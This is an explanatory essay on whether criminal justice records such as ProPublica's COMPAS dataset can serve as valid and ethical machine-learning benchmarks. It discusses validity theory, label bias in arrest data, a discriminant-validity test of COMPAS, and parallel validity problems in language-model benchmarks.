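# Can benchmarks for criminal justice and other socio-technical systems be valid and ethical?

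## Benchmarks, risk scores and the doubt about combining them

In machine learning, a benchmark is a dataset with fixed right answers together with a metric, a rule that turns a system's answers into a single number. Researchers test systems on the same cases and rank them by that number. The method developed around tasks such as speech recognition and machine translation. Researchers have also applied it to criminal justice, most often using records from Broward County, Florida, that show the risk scores people received after an arrest and whether police arrested them again.

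Such records are difficult to use as a test set. Someone who writes a digit by hand knows which digit it is, but no agency has a full record of who committed which crimes. A risk score also has no effect until a judge reads it and decides, under local rules, what to do. In *It's COMPASlicated*, Bao, Zhou and colleagues (2021) describe these problems and ask whether benchmarks for such systems "can exist in a beneficial and ethical way", which is partly a question about measurement and partly one about ethics.

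### What a benchmark is and why researchers rely on it

Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, define a benchmark as a combination of data and metric that a community of researchers adopts as a shared framework for comparing methods. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, divide the usual kind into four parts: a prediction target, a standard split of the data into training and evaluation sets, a metric, and a public leaderboard. Their example is MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. The target is the digit, from 0 to 9. Developers train a model on one part of the images and report the share of the rest that it classifies correctly. Current methods reach about 99.87%, and researchers regard the benchmark as solved.

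For a model f and n evaluation cases, the score is an average:

error(f) = (1/n) × Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the information the model receives about case i, yᵢ is the label (the recorded outcome treated as correct), and ℓ measures the gap between the model's answer and the label. In the simplest version, ℓ is 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch, so a model that disagrees with the label in 350 of 1,000 cases has an error of 0.35. The formula uses only what is in the dataset, so where a label is wrong, a model that reproduces the mistake gets a lower error than one that avoids it.

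Benchmarks spread because they gave funders and researchers a way to check large promises. In the 1960s researchers told the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) that machines would soon translate languages and recognise objects, but they failed to deliver. In the 1980s DARPA adopted what became known as the Common Task Framework, in which competitors train their systems on public data and a referee scores their entries. According to Raji and colleagues, language researchers who had produced results twice a year could now evaluate an experiment every hour. Similarly, before a common database of face images appeared in the 1990s, developers of face recognition mostly reported results on their own pictures, so nobody could make an informed comparison.

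The practice has since become what Freiesleben and Zezulka, borrowing a phrase, call the "iron rule" of machine learning: a new algorithm is justified largely by beating the best earlier result on a relevant benchmark. The protein-structure work that won a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry was proven in a contest of this type. A researcher with a new method therefore needs a dataset on which others have already published results.

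### From arrest to release decision

The Broward records come from the pretrial period, the time between arrest and the end of a case. US procedure varies by state and county, but the outline is similar. Police arrest a person and book them into jail, and a judge then decides whether to release them on their promise to return, release them on bail, or detain them. Bao and colleagues, citing Supreme Court decisions of 1951 and 1987, list preventing flight and preventing violent crime among the few concerns that justify detention.

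A risk score comes between booking and the judge's decision. It is produced by a risk assessment instrument, a scoring rule that estimates how likely a person is to have some recorded outcome, such as a new arrest or a missed court date. Broward County uses COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), made by the company Northpointe. According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, most people answer a questionnaire when they enter the jail, and the software turns their answers into scores from 1 to 10.

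Other courts use the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which relies on administrative records. The *PSA Research Summary* (2021) from Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR) reports that the PSA's developers worked from about 750,000 cases in roughly 300 jurisdictions. The PSA uses nine factors, including the person's age at arrest and whether the current offence is violent. According to the page for the *PSA Scoring App*, it produces two scores from 1 to 6, one for failure to appear (any missed court date, whether or not the person was fleeing) and one for a new arrest, and in some cases a flag for a new violent arrest.

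To turn these scores into a recommendation, each jurisdiction writes a Release Conditions Matrix, a table that pairs scores with conditions of release. APPR's *PSA Requirements* (2022) advises that the conditions should be the least restrictive that help a person return to court and obey the law, and that the matrix should never include detention or money bail. The judge then hears the prosecution and the defence, considers the score alongside the person's circumstances, and in most places can override the recommendation. Utah Courts' *Utah Public Safety Assessment Frequently Asked Questions* states that judges need not follow the recommendation and that money bail remains available. Kentucky is a partial exception, because some defendants whom the instrument rates as low risk are released automatically.

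### How one county's records became a test set

In May 2016 the investigative newsroom ProPublica published *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), an article on COMPAS that opens with two arrests. An 18-year-old Black woman had picked up a child's bicycle and scooter, worth $80, and dropped them when the child's mother came running. She had a juvenile record of misdemeanours, and COMPAS gave her a score of 8, which counts as high risk. A 41-year-old white man had shoplifted tools worth $86.35. He had served five years for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery, and COMPAS gave him a 3. Two years later the woman had no new charges, and the man was serving an eight-year sentence for another theft.

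The two stories were based on a statistical analysis. The reporters chose Broward because it was a large jurisdiction that used COMPAS in release decisions, and because Florida has strong open-records laws. They obtained the scores of all 18,610 people whom the county had assessed in 2013 and 2014, kept the 11,757 from the pretrial stage, and matched them by name and date of birth to criminal records on the county clerk's website. They counted anyone arrested again within two years as a recidivist. The follow-up was long enough for 7,214 people. Among those who were not arrested again, 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants had received a medium or high score. Among those who were arrested again, 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants had received a low score. Northpointe disputed the analysis, and the dispute led to a large literature on what makes a score fair.

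ProPublica also put the data online. The files recorded real people's race, criminal history and a yes-or-no outcome, which is nearly everything needed to test a fairness algorithm. ProPublica had assembled them to audit one tool in one county, but other researchers made them into a benchmark by running their own algorithms on them. In *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, Barenstein (2019) wrote that the dataset was perhaps the most widely used in the field. He also found that researchers had used the files as published, including a processing error that inflated the recidivism rate.

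Later counts confirm that the COMPAS dataset is popular. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) surveyed 558 articles on fairness from 2014 to June 2021. COMPAS appeared in 81 of them, second to Adult, an extract from US census data, which appeared in 118. These counts include articles that audit a dataset as well as those that test algorithms on it. In the narrower field of software engineering, *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (Nepomuceno and Petrillo, 2025) found COMPAS in 30 of 95 studies. The two surveys cover different literatures, so the difference between their shares doesn't show a trend. New work still uses the dataset, however. *Where to Intervene?* (July 2026), which compares fairness methods, uses it as one of four datasets.

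Bao and colleagues trace this persistence to the way computer scientists publish. They publish mainly at conferences, which review papers quickly. Authors sometimes add an experiment on a new dataset during a rebuttal period of less than a week, which favours any free dataset about people that includes demographic labels. Once an influential paper has used a dataset, later authors repeat the experiment to compare their results. Reviewers may reject a paper that omits this comparison, though Bao and colleagues give no figures for how often reviewers demand it.

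Published papers continue to use COMPAS despite its documented problems. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) acknowledges the objections of Bao and colleagues and notes that the dataset lacks reliable right answers, but reports COMPAS results because the method it improves on had used them. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026) describes its three datasets, including COMPAS, as well-established benchmarks in earlier fairness research. *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical* (2025) states that its datasets, including COMPAS, need no additional cleaning, although *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* had listed several repairs that COMPAS requires. In *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research*, Simson, Fabris and Kern (2024) examined 280 uses of datasets across 142 publications and warned of a vicious cycle in which researchers continue a practice because it is common.

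### What abstraction leaves out

A socio-technical system is one whose results depend on people, institutions and rules as well as on technology. Scholars in science and technology studies use the term, and Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) applied it to fairness algorithms in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*. They start from abstraction, the habit of describing a system by its inputs and outputs and ignoring everything else, which computer science relies on heavily. They argue that fairness and justice are properties of a whole institution, such as a court, and that a predictive model is only a component, so calling the model fair on its own is a category mistake, which they name the abstraction error.

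They show the mistake by drawing the boundary of the system in different places. With a narrow boundary, a researcher checks only whether the model's predictions match the labels. Most fairness research uses a somewhat wider boundary and also examines how fair the data are to different groups. Assessing fairness properly would require a boundary that includes the judge. Risk instruments predict missed court dates or new crimes, but people evaluate a court by the outcomes of its hearings, which are release, bail or detention.

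Suppose an instrument recommends strict supervision for 20% of Black defendants and 20% of white defendants. A judge follows all of these recommendations for Black defendants but only half of them for white defendants, so 20% of Black defendants and 10% of white defendants are placed under strict supervision. A benchmark would miss this disparity because it measures only the recommendations.

Selbst and colleagues call this failure to model the whole system the framing trap, and they describe four more. The portability trap is moving a method from one social setting to another as if the setting made no difference. The formalism trap is using a formula in place of a concept that people define partly through procedure and still dispute. The ripple effect trap is failing to foresee how a tool changes the people around it, for instance a judge who begins to defer to the score. The solutionism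 trap is never considering that the best remedy may involve no technology.

Portability matters most for benchmarks, because a general method is supposed to work on any dataset. For example, *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) adds COMPAS, Adult, a German credit file and a set of diabetes records to 120 tasks from US census data, to show that the model's fairness carries over to data from other sources. If Selbst and colleagues are right, a method can pass such a test and still suit none of the settings, since even two court districts may differ too much to share a tool.

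Their argument is conceptual. It uses examples but does not measure how often a fair model leads to unfair treatment. They propose that designers draw a boundary that includes at least one social element along with the technical one, without trying to model all of society, and state openly what any guarantee of fairness covers. Evaluators could then test an instrument and a judge together. In later work, *Misabstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, de Troya, Kernahan and colleagues (2025) look beyond that boundary to the political conditions that shape a design.

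### The argument against criminal justice benchmarks

Bao and seven co-authors applied this line of thought to the COMPAS dataset and related datasets. The group included both practitioners and academics, and one member, Suresh Venkatasubramanian, had also worked on the 2019 paper. They do not number their premises, so the following order is a reconstruction.

1. The labels do not record the conduct of interest. Courts worry about flight and violent crime. The datasets record missed court dates, whatever the reason for them, and new arrests, which depend on policing as well as on offending.

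2. Earlier decisions and policies shape the records. If a judge detains someone, nobody can observe whether police would have arrested that person again after release. Outcomes therefore exist only for people whom a court let go, a problem that statisticians call selective labels. The criminal histories that serve as inputs reflect the practices of local police.

3. A tool's effect depends on the discretion of officials, meaning their freedom to choose how to act on a case or a score. The guidance for the PSA rules out recommendations of detention, yet when Cook County, Illinois, adopted the instrument in 2015, it recommended detention for people with the highest risk score.

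4. The choice of task and metric settles disputed values. An algorithm that aims only at less crime in the near future favours incarceration, because a person in jail has little opportunity to offend. Other purposes of criminal justice, such as rehabilitation, drop out. Each statistical definition of fairness likewise carries its own idea of equality.

5. Presenting scores as evidence about justice does harm. Readers may mistake a contest between algorithms for a finding about courts, and the finding may then enter political debate.

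Bad labels and selective records make a benchmark score less accurate. Official discretion is a separate obstacle, since it would disconnect even an accurate score from what happens in court. The objections about values and harm would still apply if every label were correct and every judge followed the instrument.

The claim of harm has the least support. Bao and colleagues say that readers could mistake benchmark results for findings about real defendants, but they document no court or legislature that has acted on such a mistake. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models*, for example, reports that one version of its model improves fairness by 82 to 89% on its additional datasets. A hurried reader could take this as a finding about defendants, but it describes statistical gaps between groups in a dataset.

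Imperfect labels are good enough for a modest comparison of algorithms, such as checking how a new procedure behaves on data that an older one has already processed, but not for a comparison of fairness. A defender of the benchmark might answer that any comparison needs only the same labels for everyone, and *Beyond Incompatibility* takes roughly this position when it offers its COMPAS results as only a technical comparison. But *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* points out that if arrests misrepresent offending to different degrees for different racial groups, an algorithm with equal error rates on the recorded labels can have unequal error rates on actual conduct. In that case, the benchmark may rank the algorithms wrongly.

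Bao and colleagues draw the limited conclusion that researchers should not use the COMPAS dataset or similar records as a generic benchmark, meaning a convenient real-world example on which to show off a new fairness algorithm. The premises about labels and records are almost enough to establish this on their own.

Bao and colleagues ask in their abstract whether any benchmark for criminal justice, or for a similar system, can be both valid and ethical, and at the end of the paper they leave the question to future work. Their evidence mostly concerns existing pretrial records, and faults in those records do not show that better ones are impossible. To prove that no such benchmark can be both valid and ethical, someone would have to show that at least one of the faults must appear in every benchmark of this kind, however carefully people build it. Extending that conclusion from criminal justice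 to other socio-technical systems would require a separate argument. A bank, for example, can see directly whether a borrower repays, though only for the people it lent to.

Neither conclusion is an argument against using numbers. Bao and colleagues say they do not advocate "completely avoiding datasets from CJ" (criminal justice) or quantitative methods, and they encourage computer scientists to work with people who know the courts. They object to methods papers that use the data only to show that one algorithm beats another, and they exempt studies that use data to learn about the subject itself. ProPublica's original analysis is exempt by that standard, since it used Broward County's records to examine the scores the county was using.

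## What it means for a benchmark to be valid

Psychologists and test designers have argued for decades about what makes a test valid, because they try to measure things that nobody can observe directly, such as depression or mathematical ability. Risk instruments have the same problem, since nobody can observe all offending. In *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, Coston, Kawakami and colleagues (2022) apply the psychologists' vocabulary to the algorithms that courts and child welfare agencies use. They call a predictive algorithm valid when it predicts what people think it predicts.

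### Kinds of validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures the concept it is said to capture. If developers train a model of reoffending on rearrests, its construct validity depends on how closely rearrest tracks reoffending. *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (Messick, 1995) describes two ways in which a measure can fall short. It can leave out part of the concept, as arrest records leave out every crime that police never hear about. It can also pick up variation unrelated to the concept, as arrest records do when police patrol one neighbourhood more heavily than another.

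A measure has content validity if it covers the important parts of a concept. Pretrial detention is meant to prevent flight and violent crime, but ProPublica's outcome, any new arrest, leaves out flight and includes many arrests for non-violent offences. Researchers usually test content validity by asking people who know the field, and a defence lawyer could point out these problems without statistics.

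Predictive validity is the ability of a score to forecast a related event. A pretrial score has some predictive validity if people with high scores miss court more often than people with low scores. The evidence is stronger when the record of the event comes from an independent source. Coston and colleagues give the example of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which estimates the risk that a child welfare agency will remove a child from home. Its evaluators found that children with higher scores were also more likely to need hospital treatment for an injury. Hospitals record injuries separately from the agency's decisions, so the result is some evidence that the score reflects harm to children. A similar check on COMPAS would need a record of crime that did not come from the police.

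Discriminant validity requires that a measure be distinguishable from measures of other concepts. Young people are arrested more often than older people, so a score could appear to predict reoffending while measuring little more than age. Convergent validity, the opposite check, requires that different measures of the same concept agree.

External validity is the degree to which a finding holds for other people, places and times. For example, Coston and colleagues cite earlier research on police stops in New York, which showed that a model can have equal error rates for different groups among the people stopped but unequal error rates among all the city's residents. The COMPAS dataset carries a similar risk because all its records come from one county.

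### Whether consequences count

Theorists disagree about whether the effects of using a test are part of its validity. In *Test Validity and the Ethics of Assessment*, Messick (1979) treated whether a test measures what people take it to measure as a scientific question, and whether they should use it for a given purpose as an ethical one that depends on the likely social consequences. By 1995 he had combined both questions in a single concept of validity, defined as an overall judgement of how well evidence and theory support the interpretations and actions that people base on a score.

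Messick argued that consequences can reveal what a score means. Suppose a county starts using a risk score and its judges detain many more people from one neighbourhood. If an investigation finds that police there make arrests for conduct they ignore elsewhere, the detentions have exposed a fault in the measure. Messick classed harms from a faulty measure as problems of measurement, and harms from an accurate one as problems of social policy. The harm is of the second kind if people without stable housing really do miss court more often and judges respond by jailing them.

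Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, propose a much narrower definition. A test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the test results. On this view, a thermometer is valid because heat moves the mercury, regardless of how people use the reading. In an essay on Borsboom's website, Borsboom, van Heerden and Mellenbergh distinguish what validity means from how to establish it, and from the ethical question of when to use a score.

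Even the narrow definition is hard for risk instruments to meet. It requires that "dangerousness" or "risk of reoffending" exist as an attribute of a person and that this attribute produce the score. But a person's chance of arrest also depends on where police patrol, and COMPAS calculates its score from questionnaire answers and records that correlate with later arrest. Such a score could help predict arrest without measuring any attribute of the person.

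In *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, Cizek argues that "validity" has covered two incompatible concerns, support for what a score means and support for how people use it. Separating them is useful in criminal justice, because no one can then treat evidence that a score is accurate as evidence that a court should use it. There is also a practical argument for Messick's view that validity includes consequences, because otherwise a developer can call an instrument "validated" before anyone has studied what happens when judges use it.

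Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, offers an approach that doesn't require settling the dispute. People validate a proposed interpretation or use of a score, not the test itself. They write out the steps from the score to the conclusion, state the assumption behind each one, and check whether those assumptions are plausible. "Is COMPAS valid?" has no answer until someone says what they want to conclude from it. Under this approach, a county that claims an instrument will reduce jailing without increasing missed court dates needs evidence about both outcomes, whether or not it counts it as evidence of validity.

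### From a concept to a number

In *Position*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) show where such assumptions enter, using a four-level framework adapted from political science. A background concept is the whole range of meanings people attach to a word. A systematised concept is one explicit definition chosen from that range. A measurement instrument is the procedure that applies the definition, such as a scoring rule or instructions for annotators. The measurements are the values the procedure produces.

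Their example is text that demeans social groups, but the steps apply equally well to danger in a pretrial case. The background concept of danger could include any future crime, violence against anyone, or a threat to one particular victim. A committee might define it as the defendant, if released, committing a violent offence against another person before the case ends. The county's instrument might then be a search of its court records for new violent charges that matches people by name and date of birth. The measurement is a yes or no for each person.

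Problems can arise at every step. The committee may choose a definition that leaves out threats, which victims might consider essential. Even if the definition is good, charges may be a poor guide to offences. The matching procedure may confuse two people with the same name. Better software could fix the matching errors, but not a poor definition.

According to Wallach and colleagues, machine learning researchers often go straight from the background concept to an instrument. The definition is then hidden in technical choices that are hard for outsiders to inspect. If a county published its definition of danger separately, defendants, victims and public defenders could dispute it without reading any code. Wallach and colleagues add that researchers must re-examine validity whenever they move an instrument to a new setting, and that the standard of evidence should rise with the stakes.

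Wallach and colleagues argue that benchmark developers rely on one very narrow idea of validity when they treat comparing a system's answers with labelled data as validation. The comparison assumes that the labels are correct, but even a commonly used label may never have been validated. Wallach and colleagues also include consequences among the things to examine, which puts them closer to Messick than to Borsboom.

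### Five claims from one score

Kane's approach is useful for benchmarks because people draw very different conclusions from the same number. The table lists five of these conclusions, from most modest to most ambitious.

| Claim | What someone must show |
|---|---|
| A method fits this dataset better than another method | Both methods faced the same cases, labels and metric, and the gap is larger than chance would produce |
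| An instrument predicts rearrest here | The people in the data resemble those whom the court will score, and policing has not changed much since |
| It predicts offending | Arrests track offending closely enough, and to a similar degree for each group |
| Its use improves outcomes | Results are better than they would have been without the instrument, given how judges respond to it |
| The system becomes more just | The changes meet a defensible standard of justice, including for those who bear the costs |

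The validity of the COMPAS dataset differs for each claim in the table. The dataset can support the first claim if researchers limit it to agreement with the recorded labels. It gives partial support to the second, for people released in Broward County about a decade ago. The third depends on how arrest relates to crime, which researchers cannot determine from the dataset because it contains no separate measure of crime. The fourth requires comparing decisions made with and without the score. The fifth also requires a view about what courts owe to defendants, victims and the public, which no dataset can provide.

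A later claim can be true even if the one before it is false. A court might release more people by using an instrument that predicts only rearrest, and find that arrests do not rise and fewer defendants lose their jobs. The fourth claim could then be true even if the third were false. Conversely, an instrument could predict offending very well and change nothing because judges ignore it.

Much of the disagreement over criminal justice benchmarks arises because people are arguing about claims from different rows of the table. A defender who says that the COMPAS dataset allows a fair technical comparison is making the first claim, while a critic who says that it cannot show whether an algorithm is fair to defendants is denying the third or the fifth, so both can be right. The problem arises when a paper's data support the first claim but its introduction is worded like the fifth.

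### Testing whether COMPAS predicts something else

It is difficult to test directly whether a score that predicts rearrest also predicts offending, because data on actual offending are missing. It is easier to test whether the score mainly predicts something it should not. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) presents a statistical procedure for doing this and applies it to COMPAS. If a risk score predicts a person's race as well as it predicts rearrest, researchers have reason to doubt the score, just as they would doubt a drug if patients improved as much on a placebo.

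Coston chooses rearrest within two years as the permissible proxy, an outcome that the score may reasonably predict. Coston uses this label only for illustration and does not endorse rearrest as a target. The two impermissible proxies are being under 25 and being Black. Courts may be allowed to consider age, but the test checks whether the score contains information about risk beyond youth.

The procedure first converts the COMPAS scores into probabilities. A part of the data that Coston has set aside shows how often people with each score were rearrested, and a smooth curve fitted to this pattern turns every score into a chance of rearrest. A second curve turns the same scores into a chance of being under 25, and a third into a chance of being Black. The procedure then calculates a loss for each person and each outcome. With the usual choice, log loss, this is the negative logarithm of the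 probability given to what turned out to be true, so a confident mistake costs a lot. The test uses the difference between two losses:

Δᵢ = loss for the impermissible proxy − loss for rearrest

Suppose a person's score corresponds to a 60% chance of rearrest and a 30% chance of being under 25. The person is 40, and police arrest them again. The loss is −ln(0.6), or about 0.51, for rearrest and −ln(0.7), or about 0.36, for age. Subtracting the rearrest loss from the age loss gives about −0.15, which counts against the instrument because the score predicted whether this person was under 25 better than it predicted their rearrest.

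The null hypothesis is that the average difference is zero or less, meaning that the score predicts the impermissible proxy at least as well as it predicts rearrest. Coston uses a standard rank test to compare the differences across everyone in the evaluation data. The p-value is the probability of seeing evidence at least this favourable to the instrument if the null hypothesis were true. The instrument passes only if the p-value is small enough for Coston to reject the null hypothesis.

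Coston also reports the usual performance measures for comparison. One is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen person with an outcome has a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. COMPAS has an AUC of 0.70 for rearrest, 0.69 for being under 25 and 0.68 for being Black, so it ranks people by age and race almost as well as it ranks them by rearrest. Its mean squared error, another common measure, is slightly lower for age (0.23) than for rearrest (0.24), which means that by this measure it predicts age better.

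The p-value was 0.0255 for race and about 1 for age. In a single test, the race result would pass, because it is below the conventional limit of 0.05. But two tests give an instrument two chances to pass by luck, so Coston applies a correction that compares the smaller p-value with half the limit, 0.025. The race result missed this stricter limit by 0.0005. The correction stops at the first failure, so the instrument passes neither test. The paper's appendix, which lists comparisons one at a time, labels the race result a pass.

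An instrument can fail the test because it predicts the wrong thing or because the sample was too small to reveal a real difference. Coston designed the procedure to make false passes rare, but it does not guarantee that false failures are rare. Failing the test therefore does not prove that COMPAS is a disguised measure of age or race. Coston describes the result as inconclusive and recommends collecting more data.

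The age result has another possible explanation, which more data would not remove. Log loss tends to be lower for rare outcomes, even when a score contains no information about them. If a model gives everyone a probability equal to the outcome's overall rate, the average loss is 0.69 when that rate is 45% and 0.50 when it is 20%. People under 25 are a minority in the Broward data. Even among the tenth of people with the highest scores, 33% were under 25, while 73% were rearrested. Converting the scores into probabilities separately for each outcome puts them on a common scale, but rarer outcomes still tend to have lower loss.

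Coston's other example, a model that predicts law students' grades, suggests that the effect can be large. The model was barely able to distinguish applicants in the highest income group from the rest (AUC 0.54). Yet its loss was lower for income than for grades in 92% of cases, and about 92% of applicants were outside the highest income group. The p-value of 1 for age is therefore weak evidence that COMPAS mostly detects youth. The AUCs for age and rearrest do not depend on how common each outcome is, and their similarity is still a reason for concern.

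If COMPAS had passed, the result would have shown that its score predicts rearrest better than it predicts race or age. It would not have shown whether rearrest is a good stand-in for crime, because the test takes rearrest as given. An instrument that perfectly predicted where police would make their next arrests would pass easily, even if those arrests reflected patrol routes more than offending. The test also has the problem of selective labels, since its data leave out people who stayed in jail. Coston calls the test necessary but not sufficient. Failing it can cast doubt on the second or third of the five claims, but passing it cannot justify moving from the second to the third.

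### The same problem in language-model benchmarks

Weak evidence of validity is also common outside criminal justice. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for large language models, the systems behind chatbots. The benchmarks came from the proceedings of leading conferences up to 2024, and 29 experts recorded how each one defined, sampled and scored what it measured.

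About 78% of the papers defined the ability or behaviour they set out to measure, but 48% of those definitions were contested. "Harmlessness", for example, has no agreed meaning. Only 53% of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity, and the reviewers accepted even fairly modest evidence, such as an author's suggestion that a design captured users' intentions better than earlier ones. Just 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Without these, a reader can't tell whether a difference between scores of 0.70 and 0.69 is due to chance. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

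These percentages are approximate because reviewers agreed only moderately when two of them coded the same paper (0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). The shortfall in statistical testing is still too large for coding disagreements to explain.

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested validity by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks and checking whether benchmarks for the same concept ranked the models in a similar order. Benchmarks for safety concepts such as bias often ranked them differently. One question in BBQ, a widely reported bias benchmark, describes a man and a woman who go to the gym and asks which is strong. The correct answer is that there is not enough information to tell. A model may pick the man because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly, and the rankings for accuracy on BBQ resembled those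 from reasoning tests more than those from other bias tests. BBQ's accuracy score therefore has the kind of fault that Coston looked for in COMPAS.

Benchmark scores can reflect unwanted factors, such as a model's size. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) found that statistical estimates of a model's abilities, drawn from many benchmarks, often tracked its number of parameters instead. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a cruder fault in a benchmark for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in several steps), where an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline-booking tasks.

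Some benchmarks pass such checks. Desai and colleagues found that OR-Bench, which measures how often models refuse harmless requests, agreed much more closely with other tests of the same behaviour than with tests of reasoning or knowledge. They also warn that weak agreement between safety benchmarks may reflect a concept with several parts rather than badly built tests.

Researchers can make these comparisons with language models because they can give the same model dozens of different tests in an afternoon, which they cannot do with a defendant. To check a rearrest label, they need a second measure of offending that does not depend on arrest, such as a survey of victims or confidential reports by offenders.

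## Arrests and missed court dates as stand-ins for crime and flight

Independent measures of offending are scarce. *A Survey and Datasheet Repository of Publicly Available US Criminal Justice Datasets* (Zilka, Butcher and Weller, 2022) examines 30 datasets, only three of which have direct information about criminal activity. These are a national survey of crime victims, a national survey in which people report their own drug use and impaired driving, and a study that followed 1,354 young people convicted of serious offences. Most of the others, including the COMPAS dataset, start only once the police or courts are involved.

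### From an offence to an arrest

Police learn of an offence when a victim or witness reports it, or when officers discover it themselves, for example by stopping and searching people. They never learn of many offences. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) cites survey estimates that victims reported only about two in five violent victimisations in 2019. Even when officers know of an offence, they may fail to identify a suspect, or may give the suspect a warning or a fine instead of arresting them. They also sometimes arrest the wrong person.

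Label bias arises when the recorded outcome differs systematically from the true one, for instance when the gap is larger for one group than for another. If every offence had the same chance of leading to arrest, arrests would understate crime by the same proportion for everyone, and comparisons between groups would still be sound.

Suppose a county releases 1,000 people from each of two neighbourhoods, North and South. From each group, 400 people commit one offence within two years. Police patrol North more heavily, so they arrest half of the offenders there and a quarter in South. They make no wrongful arrests.

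| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| People released | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| People who offend | 400 | 400 |
| Offenders whom police arrest | 200 | 100 |
| Offenders with no recorded arrest | 200 | 300 |

A model that predicts arrest perfectly flags 200 people in North and 100 in South, and its error against the arrest labels is zero in both neighbourhoods. But a judge who reads its output as a forecast of crime will think that people from North are twice as likely to offend, when both neighbourhoods have the same rate of offending. The model also misses half of the offenders in North and three quarters of those in South.

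A second model that correctly identifies all 800 offenders would have an error of 0.25, because its predictions would differ from the labels in 500 of 2,000 cases. Among people with no recorded arrest, it would flag 200 of 800 in North (25%) and 300 of 900 in South (33%), so a fairness audit would also find it biased against South. The benchmark would rank this model below the first, even though it identifies offenders more accurately.

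Changing the metric would not help. Suppose that in another county only 200 people in North and 100 in South offend, and police arrest all of them. Its dataset could be identical to the first county's, in which case every accuracy or fairness formula would give the same result for both. The arrest model would be right about offending in the second county and wrong in the first, but only information from outside the dataset could show this.

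Label bias also means that more information can make a model worse, contrary to a common assumption. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) compares two people with the same number of past arrests, one of whom lives in a heavily policed area. The person in that area probably committed fewer offences. If the area has little effect on behaviour, that person is also less likely than the other to offend again, but more likely to be arrested. Adding the neighbourhood to a model then makes it better at predicting arrests but worse at predicting crime.

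Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove a general version of this result for models that are linear in the added feature. If, among people who are alike on the other inputs, the feature is correlated with arrest in one direction and with offending in the other, then a model without it predicts offending at least as well, measured by squared error. They also used 25,918 felony arrest cases from a large US county to compare a model that used age and past arrests with one that also used the level of policing where the arrest took place. The researchers had real data on rearrests but had to simulate offending. Which model was better depended on how strongly they assumed neighbourhood affects crime.

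### Restricting the label to violent crime

A common reply is to count only arrests for violent crime, because police have less freedom to ignore it. Some evidence supports this. The racial make-up of people arrested for violence roughly matches victims' descriptions of offenders in surveys, and several earlier studies found that police arrest Black violent offenders less often than white ones. Fogliato and colleagues examined whether arrests record violence equally across racial groups after accounting for place and circumstances.

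They used incident reports for 2007 to 2016 from the FBI's National Incident-Based Reporting System, in which police agencies describe the crimes they know about, including those that lead to no arrest. They kept only incidents from 16 states that reported all their crime data through the system in 2014, and only those with one victim and one offender, each recorded as Black or white. This left about 3.5 million incidents, more than three quarters of them simple assaults. The table gives the share that ended in arrest.

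| Offence | White offenders | Black offenders |
|---|---|---|
| Murder and non-negligent manslaughter | 73% | 67% |
| Forcible rape | 27% | 25% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |

Much of the gap comes from differences between places. In Memphis, 26% of simple assaults led to an arrest, and 89% of the offenders were Black. In and around Nashville, 54% led to an arrest, and 57% of the offenders were Black. Within each area, police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates, but combining the two areas produces a gap of 15 percentage points because many of the Black offenders were in Memphis, where arrests were rarer.

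Fogliato and colleagues suggest that police may put less effort into investigating some crimes against Black victims, or that residents who distrust the police may be less willing to help them. Their data cannot show which explanation is right, and agencies may also differ in how they record incidents.

They then used regression to adjust for circumstances such as injuries, weapons and whether the victim knew the offender. White offenders were still somewhat more likely to be arrested for robbery and assault, though the difference for assault was close to zero. The differences for rape and murder were not statistically significant. But when they re-estimated the model on differently weighted samples, the race effect changed in size and sometimes in direction. For simple assaults on Black victims, for example, white offenders appeared less likely to be arrested. They concluded that a single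 estimate of the effect of race would be misleading.

The study leaves out crimes that police never heard about, and some agencies may not have reported incidents that led to no arrest. It also counts most Hispanic people as white. Because the records do not identify offenders, researchers cannot use them to follow people over time and measure how often a rearrest label is wrong. Even so, the differences between cities are too large to ignore in a benchmark. A simple assault reported in Nashville is about twice as likely to lead to an arrest as one reported in Memphis, so a model trained on data from both cities would tend to underestimate offending among the kinds of people who are more common in Memphis.

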